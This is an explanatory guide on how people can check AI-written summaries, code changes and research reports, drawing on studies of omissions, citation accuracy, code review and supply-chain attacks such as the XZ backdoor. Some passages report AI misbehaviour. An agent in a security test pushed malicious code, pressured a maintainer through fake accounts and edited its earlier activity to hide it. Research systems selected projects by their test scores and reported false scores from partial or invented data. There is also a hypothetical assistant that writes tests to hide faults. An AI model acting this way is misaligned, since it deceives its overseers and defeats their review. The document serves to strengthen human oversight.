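Lawyers have a standard method, the *elusion test*, for estimating how much a search has missed. In US lawsuits, each side may have to hand over the relevant documents from a collection too large for anyone to read in full. Lawyers use search terms or software to pick out the documents that are probably relevant, and set the rest aside. To run the test, they read a random sample of the discarded documents and count the relevant ones. In a decision summarised by the law firm Sidley, a court-appointed official put the typical sample at 1,000 to 2,400 documents.

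Suppose lawyers have discarded 100,000 documents. They read a random 1,500 and find three that are relevant. The *elusion rate* is 3/1,500, or 0.2%, which suggests that the discard pile contains about 200 relevant documents.

The estimate is rough because the lawyers found only three relevant documents. An exact 95% interval runs from about 0.04% to 0.58%, or about 40 to 580 relevant documents in the pile. Even if the lawyers had found none, the rule for clean samples would exclude only rates above 0.2%, or about 200 documents.

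How much the missed documents matter depends on how many relevant documents the lawyers already have. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, a guide from an association of legal document specialists, uses the elusion rate to estimate *recall*, the share of all relevant documents that the search found. If the lawyers have found 4,000 relevant documents and missed an estimated 200, recall is about 4,000/4,200, or 95%, with a range of 87% to 99%. If they have found only 400, the same sample puts recall at about 67%, with a range of 41% to 91%.

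These estimates assume that reviewers judged every document correctly. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that testing only the discard pile can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers marked relevant or irrelevant.

The test measures how many relevant documents the search missed, not how important they are. A single letter that could decide the case has a 1.5% chance of being in the sample. Even when the sample contains relevant documents, the parties may disagree about what to do next. In a court opinion published by FindLaw, the company Deal Genius had found two relevant documents in its sample but refused to search the pile further, arguing that the other side's proposed search term had no connection to those documents.

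The manager can run a similar test on the parts of the file that the summary doesn't cover. A lawyer asks whether a discarded document is relevant, but almost every page of the supplier's file is relevant to the renewal, and a one-page summary has to leave out most of them. The manager should therefore apply a stricter standard and count a passage as an omission only if it could change the decision.

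### How often do AI summaries leave things out?

Leaving out a few words can change what a summary says. A trial may find that a drug helped its participants, while the summary reports that the drug helps patients. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, looked for such changes in 4,900 summaries that ten AI models wrote of scientific texts. They counted a conclusion as broadened if it dropped a quantity or a reference to particular people, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

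Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. The table shows how many more of the AI summaries contained one.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request that also asked the model to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 more | 73 more |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 more | 60 more |
| DeepSeek | 26 more | 67 more |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 more | 4 more |

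Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for three of these four models. On full medical articles, the odds that an AI summary contained a broad conclusion were 4.85 times the odds for expert-written summaries in a medical journal's digest.

The measure is strict because it counts changing "reduced" to "reduces" as broadening, although many readers would not be misled by that change. Peters and Chin-Yee also did not assess whether the broader conclusions were justified. The models date from March 2025 or earlier.

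Newer models still overstate research. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked models whether anyone had already studied specific research questions. They often cited a paper as almost answering a question when it differed in several key parts, such as the method or the outcome. In one set of questions, three models made 138 such errors, but they rejected 120 of those claims when Zyskind asked them to check the cited papers separately. So the models could usually recognise the differences their answers had left out, and an overseer may get a better account by asking about one source at a time.

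The best evidence on omitted facts comes from medicine. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected written comments from ten doctors on 147 AI summaries of patients' records. The doctors mentioned missing information 46 times and invented or wrong information five times. One summary left out that a patient was undergoing tests for a kidney transplant, although one of the notes it summarized said so.

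Other studies found a smaller difference between the rates of omissions and inventions. Kahl and colleagues cite one that put omissions at 3.45% and inventions at 1.47%. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, found omissions in 47% of summaries and inventions in 42%. Some of those inventions were artifacts of the test, because the model filled in words that had been blacked out in the notes. The doctors' comments did not come from a systematic search for errors, and their tool used a 2023 model that could read only a few notes at once. All three studies suggest that omissions are at least as common as inventions, but they don't establish a reliable ratio.

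People leave things out too. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries of simulated primary care electronic health records*, clinicians rated the AI summary above the clinician's in 25 of 70 cases, partly because the AI had not omitted important information.

### A list built from past summaries

An AI system can help an overseer trace from source to report, if it has a sound basis for deciding what matters. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, took that basis from summaries that hospital doctors had written before AI tools became common. Using 5,000 hospital stays, they trained a model to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a doctor would include in a summary. For a new patient, the system works in three steps:

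1. It ranks every sentence in the notes by how likely a doctor would be to include its content.
2. A language model checks whether the AI summary covers each of the top 100 sentences.
3. The system shows the reader the sentences that the summary doesn't cover.

Two doctors reviewed the ten possible omissions that the system ranked highest for each of 25 AI summaries. On average, at least one doctor confirmed 5.6 of the ten as meaningful, and both confirmed 2.8. When a general-purpose language model chose the important sentences instead, the averages were 3.3 and 0.7. Checking a summary took under 20 seconds and cost between $0.03 and $0.13.

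The doctors agreed on only half of the omissions that either had confirmed, which shows how much depends on what the reader considers important. They also saw an AI-written explanation of each sentence's context, which may have influenced them. Nobody measured how many omissions the system missed, because doctors would have had to read about 580 sentences per patient. The system will also tend to miss whatever doctors habitually leave out. A list based on past contract summaries would have the same weakness for the manager if those summaries had never mentioned brakes.

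Flagging possible omissions seems to help readers. In a preliminary study of 75 reviews, clinicians caught 50.4% of omissions unaided (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, *CARE*, 2026). With a system that flagged source sentences, coverage rose to 79.0% with no increase in review time. The clinicians' own detection rose only to 60.3%, so much of the gain apparently came from the flags themselves.

Once an overseer knows which fact to look for, another method tests whether the summary depends on it. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, change one fact in the source, such as "three quarters" to "two thirds", and leave the summary alone. They then calculate

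Δ = ℓ(*S* | *X*) − ℓ(*S* | *X′*),

where *X* is the original source, *X′* is the altered source, and ℓ is the average log-probability per token that a language model gives the summary *S*. If the summary includes the fact, altering the source should make the summary less likely, so Δ should be large. If the summary omits the fact, Δ should be close to zero.

The method scored between 0.764 and 0.825 on 80 pairs of summaries, one with the fact and one without, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best of the other methods tested scored 0.640. But when the researchers adjusted for the effect of harmless rewording, the method's scores fell to between 0.591 and 0.624, so it partly detects changes in wording instead of meaning. It also doesn't choose which facts to check, so the overseer still needs a list of them.

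### Originals behind the summary

Rule 1006 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence lets a party use a summary, chart or calculation to prove the content of records that are too long to read at a trial. Under the current text, in force since December 2024, the court may accept the summary as evidence even if nobody has introduced the records. But the party must make the originals or duplicates available for the other parties to examine or copy at a reasonable time and place, and the court may order the party to produce them.

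The rule relies on an opponent who has full access to the records and a reason to look for what the summary omits. It doesn't require the judge or jury to read the records. This resembles the debate results, in which the judge reads very little but every page must be available. A manager with no opponent gets much less protection from a link to the full file, because the file may go unread. The manager could ask a colleague or a second AI system to argue against renewal using the complete file.

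*AS 1105* instead covers how much weight to give each piece of evidence. The table applies the standard's general ranking to the supplier's file.

| More reliable | Less reliable | Example for the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company | Evidence only from inside the company | The inspector's letter is better than the supplier's own assurance |
| Evidence the auditor obtains directly | Evidence the auditor obtains indirectly | A page the manager opens is better than the assistant's account of it |
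| Original documents | Copies, scans and other conversions | The signed inspection report is better than text extracted from a scan |

Auditors call asking the assistant "Did you leave out anything important?" *inquiry*. According to the PCAOB, inquiry of a company's staff is not enough by itself to support a conclusion about an important claim. Gathering more evidence of the same kind doesn't make up for its poor quality, so five reassuring answers from the assistant are no substitute for opening the inspection report. The PCAOB's standard also says that auditors cannot project results from items they picked by hand onto the whole. A manager who opens the three most worrying letters and finds them harmless still knows little about the rest of the file.

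Auditors must also test whether the information a company gives them is complete. If the supplier removed the inspector's letter before sending the file, the summary could cover everything in the file, and checking random pages would never reveal that the letter was missing. The manager would have to start from a source outside the file, for example by asking the inspectors for a list of their visits.

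## What must a code reviewer see for themselves?

Software can also differ from the material its reviewers received. Developers usually propose a code change as a *pull request*, which contains the changed lines and a written description. Someone reviews it before the change becomes part of the main program. When an AI assistant writes the change, the reviewer can look at seven things.

| What the reviewer sees | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
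|---|---|---|
| The assistant's description | The purpose and main parts of the change | Anything the assistant got wrong or left out |
| The assistant's review comments | Faults the assistant noticed | Faults it overlooked or hid |
| The changed lines | Changes that the description invents or omits | Faults in other code that these lines call |
| The surrounding code | How the change fits the rest of the program | Behaviour that is hard to predict by reading |
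| The tests and their results | Whether the program gives the expected answer in chosen cases | Cases nobody chose, and wrong expectations |
| The running program | What happens on inputs the reviewer picks | Rare or deliberately hidden behaviour |
| The files actually shipped | Whether users get the program that the reviewer examined | Faults already in the reviewed code |

### An accurate description of a faulty change

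Suppose the manager's company pays suppliers through its own software. The contract sets a penalty of 2% of an order's value for each day it is late, with no bonus for early delivery. An assistant adds the penalty to the program and describes the change as follows: "Multiplies 2% of the order's value by the number of days late, using the existing function `days_late`, and subtracts the result from the payment." The changed lines are:

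`penalty = 0.02 * order_value * days_late(order)`
`payment = order_value - penalty`

The description matches both lines. The fault is in `days_late`, a function in another file that the assistant did not change. It subtracts the due date from the delivery date, so it returns −3 for an order that arrives three days early. A colleague wrote it years ago for a delivery report, where negative numbers were useful. In the new code, a negative number of days produces a negative penalty, and subtracting that raises the payment. The company now pays $10,600 for a $10,000 order that arrives three days early.

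Even a skilled reviewer cannot detect this from the description and the changed lines alone, because the same two lines would be correct if `days_late` returned zero for early orders. The reviewer has to open the function or run the program.

Descriptions written by AI agents may be prone to this weakness. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that these descriptions generally match the code edits. But *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents describe the individual steps of a change well but summarise the whole change worse than people do. Both studies measured how similar texts are, which would not expose the fault in the penalty.

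Clear mismatches between description and code seem to be uncommon. An automatic screen by Gong and colleagues flagged 1.7% of 23,247 pull requests written by AI agents, with rates from 0.4% to 8.7% depending on the agent. The screen missed about 45% of the mismatches in a sample that people also checked. Projects accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Reviewers may have noticed the mismatches, or the flagged work may have been worse in other ways. Some of it was unfinished. The researchers advise reviewers to check first whether a pull request contains any changes, which requires no programming knowledge.

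### What reviewers catch with an AI's account

*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) is the closest human test of the penalty example. Virk and Liu showed marketing and sales professionals an AI system's descriptions of its own data analyses, without the code. They had corrected the descriptions to match the code, so any remaining flaw was in the analysis method. They warned participants that the AI often made mistakes and offered a bonus to those best at finding them.

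Participants still missed many serious flaws, and no flaw was obvious to everyone. In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000, and five of ten participants noticed. In a second survey, eight of nine noticed when the description listed the AI's steps separately, but only four of nine did when it also suggested alternatives to each step. These groups are too small to give precise rates, but the layout of a description may matter.

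Participants were worse at noticing what the AI had left out. Most didn't object when it explained peaks in sales without considering holidays, although marketing professionals know that holidays affect sales. Nobody pointed out that it had left out useful variables, such as the delayed effects of advertising.

Professional programmers can also depend too much on an AI's account. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 faults in small programs and asked 29 developers to review them. Some developers started from a review by ChatGPT, which on average listed 42% of the planted faults. Their final reviews listed a median of 50%, the same as reviews by developers who worked without AI, and they saved no time.

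The developers kept 89% of ChatGPT's comments on average and mostly looked at the lines it had mentioned. In a third version of the experiment, the researchers supplied a review that listed every planted fault and presented it as AI-written. Developers typically reported all of the faults, so their results depended heavily on the review they started from. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing people an AI review only after they have submitted their own. The experiment had just 24 reviews in each version, so it could have missed moderate differences. It also used a model from the GPT-4 era, and newer models would probably list more faults.

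More recent experiments measure trust and attention but not how many wrong AI comments people catch. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) gave 34 people with programming experience an AI's recommendation to accept or reject a change. Participants followed the recommendation 89% of the time when it came with review comments, but agreement alone does not measure overreliance. Adding explanations beside the code produced the highest trust but not the highest agreement.

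*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) reports an eye-tracking study of 32 software practitioners. The participants spent up to 60% longer looking at code labelled as AI-written, but their eye movements did not suggest that they read it more thoroughly. All the code was written by humans. The researchers planted faults in it to make the task realistic but did not count how many the participants found.

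Outside the laboratory, reviewers may be paying less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counted human comments per thousand changed lines in public AI research projects. By June 2026, the rate for AI-assisted changes had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level, and the rate for other changes had fallen to 46%. Comments are only an indirect sign of attention. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists as an open question which kinds of evidence improve the review of AI-written changes.

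### AI critics

A second AI system can look for faults that a person would miss. In an early example, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to criticise code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into AI-written programs and recorded each one. They then rated several critiques of each program, and training rewarded the model for the kind they rated highly.

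CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. But it also reported more bugs that did not exist. A critique that lists more problems is more likely to include a real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. The researchers could raise or lower both rates by adjusting the length of the critiques, but they did not know which balance was best.

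Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete the bad ones found about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer false alarms. However, the programs were short and the test did not include changes spread over several files, so we can learn little from it about faults like the one in `days_late`.

Current AI reviewers still miss many faults, even though they can open other files and run the program. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on 90 changes that AI agents had made to Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. The reviewers had access to the whole codebase and could write their own tests. Across nine settings, they accepted between 45% and 78% of the wrong changes. They rejected about 9% of the correct ones overall.

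A pass from such a reviewer is useful but limited. By the researchers' count, stricter tests reject 16.7% of the Django changes that pass the benchmark. If a reviewer accepts 45% of wrong changes and 91% of correct ones, the share of accepted changes that are wrong is

(0.167 × 0.45) / (0.167 × 0.45 + 0.833 × 0.91) ≈ 9%.

The AI review therefore roughly halves the share of wrong changes. This estimate depends on the strict tests being fair, but for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required what the failed test checked. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose software uses AI reviewers in this way.

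Other AI reviewers raise many more false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often rejected correct programs, and that more elaborate instructions could make this worse. According to research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), comments and other context outside the code can also change AI security reviewers' verdicts. That is a reason to have an AI critic judge the code before it sees the assistant's description.

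### Checking without reading code

A manager who cannot program can still find the error in the penalty. Learning a little programming may not help much, since *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025) found that beginners often assumed AI-written code was correct. The contract is better evidence for the manager because it determines what the program should do in each case.

Before running anything, the manager writes down some deliveries and works out the penalties by hand. The most useful examples are *boundary cases*, where the rule changes or an input is unusual. Here the boundary is the due date, so the manager tries a $10,000 order with delivery dates on both sides of it.

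| Delivery | Penalty under the contract | Penalty in the program |
|---|---|---|
| Three days late | $600 | $600 |
| One day late | $200 | $200 |
| On the due date | $0 | $0 |
| One day early | $0 | −$200 |
| Three days early | $0 | −$600 |

The first three rows look fine, but the fourth shows the fault. The manager can also try other cases, such as an order that never arrived or one with a value of zero. They can also ask a colleague to run last year's orders through the old and new versions in a test copy of the system and list every payment that differs. Any early order on the list would be suspicious, because the change should affect only late ones.

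The manager should then ask for a *reproducible test*, one that anyone can run on the same version of the program and get the same result. It should record the version, the inputs, the expected answers and where those answers come from. Someone other than the assistant should write it from the contract, without looking at the new code. The test should fail on the faulty version and pass after the repair, because a test that passes on both cannot detect this fault.

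Running the program shows only how it behaves in the cases people try. If random past orders all produce correct payments, the formula for clean checks gives an upper bound on the error rate among similar orders. It does not rule out that a deceptive assistant has chosen a rare input to trigger different behaviour.

### What the assistant's own tests leave open

An assistant will often submit tests with its code and report that they all pass. If someone else runs the tests and they pass, this confirms that the program produces the expected results in those cases, but the expected results may be wrong. An assistant that misread the contract could write a test with an expected penalty of −$600 for an order three days early, and the faulty program would pass.

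The assistant also chooses which cases to test. It could test only late orders, either because it didn't think of early ones or because it wanted to hide the fault. Training can reward this kind of selection, as with the programming model that learned to pass its evaluators' simple tests while failing many others.

Independent tests are better but can still be too weak. The 90 Django changes passed tests from a benchmark that people had screened for fairness. Across the whole benchmark, Shen and colleagues counted 14,446 AI-written changes that passed, but stricter tests rejected 18.6% of them.

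Reviewers can also miss a defect because they haven't been told the requirement it violates. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a function whose method for estimating a rate broke an unstated convention. An AI reviewer examined it five times, and each time it complained about something else and declared the function correct, because nothing in the code indicated which method the users needed. Similarly, unless the contract or someone who knows it supplies the "no bonus" rule, neither a reviewer nor a test writer has any reason to object to a negative penalty.

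### The files that actually run

All this checking is wasted if the computer runs code other than what was reviewed. Open-source developers keep their code in a public *repository*, which records each change. For a release, they often pack the code into an archive, which other organisations use to build the program. The archive may contain files that are not in the repository, sometimes for ordinary technical reasons.

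In March 2024, this gap helped conceal an attack on XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that many other programs use. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that someone had planted a backdoor, hidden code that gives an attacker access. Part of it was only in the release archives, including those for versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, so a reviewer who read every line in the repository would have missed that part. Freund found the backdoor through the behavior of the running program, after noticing that remote logins were using unusually large amounts of processor time.

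*Not In My Git Yard* (2026) describes earlier attacks of this kind, which put backdoors in the official release packages of two file-transfer programs, vsFTPd and ProFTPD. It also notes that the XZ backdoor became active only when OpenSSH, a remote-login program, used the library. Ordinary compression tests would not have triggered it.

A digital signature on the release would not have solved the problem, because it shows that the holder of a secret key approved a file, but not that the file matches the reviewed code. In the email discussion after Freund's message, Liguori (2024) warned that the attacker clearly had the signing key.

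*Reproducible builds* let outsiders check that a program matches its source code. The developer publishes the source code and the exact tools and settings for turning it into a program. If the build is reproducible, anyone who uses them gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Several organisations build the program separately and compare *hashes*, short fingerprints that in practice change whenever a file changes. If the developer's file has a different hash, the developer must explain why.

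Organisations comparing their builds have to start from the reviewed repository. If they all start from the same tampered archive, their programs will match and all contain the backdoor. The release archive therefore needs its own check against the repository. Reproducible builds also cannot detect malicious code in the repository itself, where other parts of the XZ backdoor were stored.

### Records that the assistant cannot change

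An overseer also needs to know that nobody has replaced a file or altered a test result after the review. One remedy is a signed log, kept by an organisation that neither the developer nor the assistant controls. Each new entry *eᵢ*, such as the hash of a release or the result of a test, goes into the log together with the previous fingerprint:

*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ*₋₁, *eᵢ*),

where *H* is the function that produces hashes. Changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint. The log's keeper signs the latest fingerprint and gives copies to outsiders, who can then detect any rewriting of the entries before it. If the assistant controlled the log and nobody else had a copy, it could simply recalculate the whole chain.

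For the payment software, a separate system could fetch the proposed version, run the colleague's tests and log the results with the hashes of the program and the tests. The manager would approve the program's hash, and the company's computers would refuse to install any file with a different hash. The separate system has to run the tests itself instead of copying the assistant's report, because the log would preserve false results as well as true ones. The manager can protect the supplier's file similarly by storing a copy and its hash before the assistant can access it.

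An incident in July 2026 illustrates why the assistant should not hold the only record. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, an AI agent in a cybersecurity test submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to press its maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and when people challenged the submission in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, and it found no evidence of real-world harm.

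## What must the user of an AI research assistant check?

An AI research assistant searches the literature, sometimes analyses data, and writes a report with citations. Suppose the supplier wants fewer safety inspections because it has fitted its lorries with sensors that warn of worn brakes. The manager asks a research assistant whether such sensors prevent failures. Its report includes the sentence "In a 2024 trial, brake sensors cut brake failures by 40%", with a link to a paper.

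The manager can check this sentence in four ways, each usually more expensive than the last. The trial and its figures are made up.

| Check | What the manager finds | Can a non-expert do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | A library catalogue lists the paper under the same title, authors and year | Yes, and software can do much of the work |
| Does it support the sentence? | The 40% applies only to lorries under five years old, and most of the supplier's are older | Often, if the claim is a figure or a plain statement |
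| Is the selection of sources fair? | Four other trials found reductions of 0% to 10% | Partly, because finding other studies is easier than weighing them |
| Can someone rerun the analysis? | The published data give a reduction of 18%, not 40% | Rarely without help |

The last result comes from ten lorries excluded from the trial's analysis because their sensors had stopped working. Without these ten, there were 12 brake failures in 100 lorries with sensors and 20 in 100 without, a reduction of 40%. Six of the ten had brake failures. Including all ten gives 18 failures in 110 lorries, or 16.4%, which is only 18% below the 20% rate without sensors.

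As a rough guide to how long checking might take, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) assume in *Kosmos* that an expert needs 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours to complete a data analysis. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, a displayed citation often shows only whether the source exists, and it isn't always reliable even for that.

### Does the source exist?

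In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links that ten AI systems gave in answer to research questions. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the links did not work. They looked for the dead links in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. For 3% to 13% of all links, the page was dead and the archive had no copy, so it had probably never existed, though the archive may have missed some real pages.

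Two of the ten systems were deep-research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports. Together they apparently invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the other eight systems. But Google's agent had a rate of 13.3% and OpenAI's only 3.5%, so the average is a poor estimate of any particular agent's rate.

Software can fix most dead links. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a link checker and let them correct their answers, the share of dead links fell from 5–16% to below 1%. The checker could not classify another 11–20% of links, often because a website blocked automated visits or required payment. A smaller model given the same tool kept proposing links that the tool had flagged.

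A working link may still lead to the wrong paper, so the manager should also compare the title, authors and year. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* compared the model's citations for orthopaedic recommendations with the records in PubMed, a medical database. Only 49.34% were correct in every detail. The study treats this as an upper limit on reliability, because nobody checked whether the papers supported the recommendations. However, small typing errors also counted as mistakes, and readers can still find the right paper despite them.

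### Does the source support the sentence?

Real, relevant sources often don't support the sentences that cite them. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on research questions. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of the pages were on the right topic. But the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the sentences, depending on the model.

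An AI judge made these decisions after the researchers had reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgments by hand. It counted a sentence as unsupported if the source contradicted it, lacked the information or left the matter uncertain. The method may overstate the number of unsupported sentences, because the software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any it was not there to support.

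Citations got worse when Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on two models' search-tool calls from 2 to 150. The share of supported sentences fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while over 92% of links still worked and led to relevant pages. The manager therefore shouldn't take a long search or a long list of sources as a sign that the sentences are accurate.

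*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) ran 303 questions through nine public search and research systems in August 2025. In the deep-research systems, about 40% to 80% of citations supported their statements. An AI judge again assessed the support, and its judgments correlated only moderately with people's (0.62) on 100 test cases. SourceCheckup, an earlier test of medical answers, also found that answers with valid links were not always fully supported, even when the models had retrieved sources before answering.

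A non-expert can open a paper and look for the 40%, then check which lorries it covers. Technical claims are harder for them to check. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, found that people evaluating AI answers often confused an answer's correctness with its relevance or its grounding in sources. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface features such as fluent writing.

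Even specialists can do badly at checking an AI's claims. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists to check AI reports on questions from their own fields. Hidden among the claims were 143 with known answers, 120 of which contained a planted error. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the 143 correctly, so they must have accepted at least 33 of the planted errors. Someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%.

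The specialists then saw an AI system's verdicts and evidence, and could revise their own verdicts. The table is based on the proportions Huang and colleagues report for this first revision.

| | Specialists alone | After seeing the AI's verdict and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (104 claims) | 62% correct | 92% correct |
| AI wrong (39 claims) | 59% correct | 49% correct |
| All 143 claims | 61% correct | 80% correct |

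The AI's evidence helped the specialists a lot on average, but they did somewhat worse when the AI was wrong. They corrected none of the 16 claims that both they and the AI had initially misjudged. After two more rounds with stronger AI systems, their overall accuracy reached 90.9%. No group repeated the task without AI, so some of the gain may have come from looking at the same claims again.

### Is the selection of sources fair?

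A report can cite a real trial accurately and omit four others that contradict it. Huang and colleagues therefore checked claims against the wider scientific literature, not just the cited papers. Excluding the planted errors, 27.0% of the claims in their test set were unsupported. They chose important and risky claims, so the rate for whole reports may be lower.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues measured balance with 168 questions on disputed topics, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" They counted an answer as one-sided if all its arguments supported the same side. By this standard, 55% to 95% of the deep-research systems' answers were one-sided. A single opposing statement was enough for an answer to pass, but the test also penalised one-sided answers to some questions where the evidence does favour one side.

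The researchers also found that GPT-5's deep-research mode could give one-sided answers in opposite directions when they reversed the wording of a question. The manager can do the same without any expertise, by asking one assistant why brake sensors prevent failures and another why they don't. A trial that appears in only one answer is worth reading. Both assistants may miss the same trial, so the manager can also search a library database directly. To find missing trials, as with omissions from a summary, the manager has to start from something the assistant did not choose.

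When an assistant runs its own experiments, the selection can happen before it writes anything. Suppose it tests 20 useless methods, each with a 5% chance of looking effective by luck. The chance that at least one looks effective is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A paper that described only a method that looked effective would give a reader no reason to doubt the result.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for this behaviour in two open-source systems that do machine-learning research and write papers about it. Researchers normally develop a method on one set of data and use a separate test set only once, at the end. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate projects and reversed their test scores, so that the project with the worst results in development had the best test score. After the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 chose that project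 49% of the time, up from 0%, and Agent Laboratory chose it 10% of the time, up from 1%. Both systems were therefore partly selecting projects by their test scores, which makes the reported results look better than they should.

### Can someone rerun the analysis?

Luo and colleagues also ran the same systems on data in which 20% or 30% of the test answers were deliberately wrong. Even a perfect method would score only about 80% or 70% on such data, but four of 20 papers by The AI Scientist v2 reported scores of 97% to 100%. The system had often used only part of the supplied data or made up its own, and its papers did not always mention this. Rerunning the method on the supplied data would have exposed the false scores.

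The researchers also tested whether an AI auditor could detect four flaws, including this kind of selection and the use of test data in training. They prepared 200 cases for each flaw, half of them faulty, and planted some of the flaws.

| What the auditor saw | Accuracy | Flawed cases caught | Sound cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 51% | 47% | 44% |
| Paper, code and logs | 74% | 78% | 30% |

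With only the paper, the auditor did little better than guessing. AI judges performed similarly when they had to assess an answer without its sources. The code and logs helped considerably, but the auditor still missed about a fifth of the flaws. These records would also be less useful if a deceptive assistant could edit them.

Most managers can't rerun an analysis themselves, but they can ask whether the data and code are available and have a statistician try. Rerunning the original code shows whether it produces the published number. It doesn't reveal that the ten excluded lorries should have been included, because the code excludes them every time. Finding that mistake requires a fresh analysis of the complete data.

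### What scientists found in Kosmos's reports

Mitchener and colleagues used new analyses to test Kosmos, a system from the company Edison Scientific that analyses a dataset, searches the literature and writes reports. They asked scientists to mark each of 102 statements from three reports as supported or refuted.

The scientists did not see the code or papers behind the statements. They checked data claims by writing their own analysis and literature claims by searching for evidence themselves. For synthesis, where Kosmos interpreted its findings, they decided whether the conclusion followed reasonably from the rest of the report. The counts in the table are inferred from the published percentages.

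| Type of statement | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

In one refuted data claim, Kosmos mixed up the values for some mice, which made a weak correlation look strong. In one refuted synthesis, it noted that a type of fat had risen from about 30% to 31% of a group of fats in the brains of cooled mice. It interpreted this as protecting cell membranes from the cold. The scientist objected that the change might be too small to matter and that untreated mice fell between the two groups.

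With only 19 synthesis statements, their true accuracy rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 80%. But if synthesis statements were as accurate as the other types, chance would produce a difference this large only about 2% of the time, assuming the statements were independent. The company that makes Kosmos chose the three reports.

The synthesis figure may be too high, because the scientists had to assume that the findings behind each conclusion were correct. If a conclusion depends on one data claim and errors in the two are independent, the chance that both are right is 0.855 × 0.579, or about 50%.

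The manager should therefore give the conclusions more attention than their number suggests. In these reports, 42% of synthesis statements contained an error, compared with 16% of the other statements. Mitchener and colleagues report that each discovery Kosmos describes has about 25 claims. If the proportion of synthesis statements is similar, about five of those claims are synthesis, which is few enough for the manager to check them all.

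These checks don't require the raw data, but they often require knowledge of the field. A non-expert can still ask what else could explain a result and whether the effect is large enough to matter. Citation checks alone would miss most of these bad inferences. Kosmos dates from November 2025, so its error rates may not apply to current systems.

### When a summary is more useful than the evidence

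Checking everything behind one Kosmos run would be impractical, so an overseer has to rely on some kind of summary. In an average run, Kosmos reads 1,500 papers and completes 166 data analyses. By the company's own time estimates, that would take one expert 375 hours of reading and 332 hours of analysis, or about four months of work.

An experiment from July 2026 tested how much a good summary can convey, using invented languages in place of research. The researchers created 48 languages, each with a few common grammar rules and some rare exceptions. A strong AI model saw 100 phrases with their English translations and wrote a short summary of the grammar. A weaker model, Gemma-3-12B, then translated 40 new phrases. Both models had a glossary, so the summary had to cover only the grammar.

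| What the weaker model had, besides the glossary | Phrases translated correctly |
|---|---|
| All 100 examples | 40% |
| Best 150-token summary (roughly 110 words) | 43% |
| Both | 50% |

The difference between 40% and 43% could be due to chance, so the summary was about as useful as the 100 examples. It was more useful than the complete list of rules the researchers used to build the language. A further test suggested this was because the strong model expressed the rules more clearly, not because it left out confusing exceptions.

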